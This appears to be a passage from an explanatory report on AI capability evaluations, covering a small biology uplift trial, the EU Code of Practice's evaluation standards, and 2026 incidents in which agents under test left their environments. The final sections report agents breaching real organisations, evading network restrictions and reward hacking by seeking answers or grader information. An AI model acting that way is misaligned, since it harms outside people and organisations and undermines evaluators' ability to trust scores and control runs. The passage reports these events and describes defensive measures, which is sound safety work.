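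Models had already done very well on written biology tests, so this result is evidence that a high score need not translate into practical help. But the trial was too small to rule out that models helped. About 4 of 77 people succeeded with a model and 5 of 76 without one. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a 95% interval from roughly 9 points worse with a model to 6 points better, which would almost double the success rate. By the sample-size formula used earlier, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

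When very few people finish, results on individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial also can't show how much models help trained biologists, who might ask better questions and recognise bad advice. It can't show how much current models would help either, because frontier models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. A laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, so even one repeated immediately would test models that developers had already replaced.

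### What the EU Code requires

Since 2025, the European Union has had a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, and the people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, including Appendix 3, which sets standards for evaluations:

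- **Rigour:** Evaluations must have internal validity and external validity, and others must be able to reproduce them.
- **Elicitation:** Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model, and reduce the risk that it deceives them. They must match the skills of the relevant attackers and the tools the model will have in use.
- **Safeguards:** Where a safety decision depends on safeguards, developers must test them under attack.
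- **People and resources:** Evaluators need technical and subject expertise, for example a relevant PhD or three years' experience. They must have enough computing power, adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. At least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.
- **Outside evaluators:** Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for models similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The other is for developers who searched early and found nobody suitable, who must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

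Appendix 3 does not name benchmarks or set pass marks. Developers define their own levels of risk and have to justify them, so two companies could both follow the Code and reach different decisions about equally capable models.

Benchmark scores matter most when a developer claims the exception for similar models. A new model qualifies only if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error, because that error can be large. If two models both score 60% on separate samples of 200 questions, the new one could be almost 10 percentage points better. A developer who relied only on the equal scores might skip an outside evaluation that the model needed.

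Developers already report some of the elicitation that the Code requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's Appendix 3. Examples include flexible token limits in cyber tests and best-of-five scoring on weapons questions.

### When agents leave the test environment

Strong elicitation requires a capable model with good tools, a large budget and few safeguards. That combination is also the most dangerous if the test environment isn't secure. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems several times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI reported that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations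 had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Such incidents also affect the scores. An agent that leaves the environment may be looking for the answers or information about the grader, so a pass may reflect reward hacking. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI strengthened its controls and paused some training. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. AISI changed the security of its evaluations and published an update in October.

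Evaluators can reduce the risk by cutting the test environment off from the internet, giving agents only temporary passwords that work nowhere else, and having someone monitor each run who can stop it. They should also test the barriers before putting a capable model behind them. A real attacker could look things up online, so evaluators who test offline may underestimate a model that depends on outside information. They can partly correct for this by copying harmless reference material into the environment in advance.
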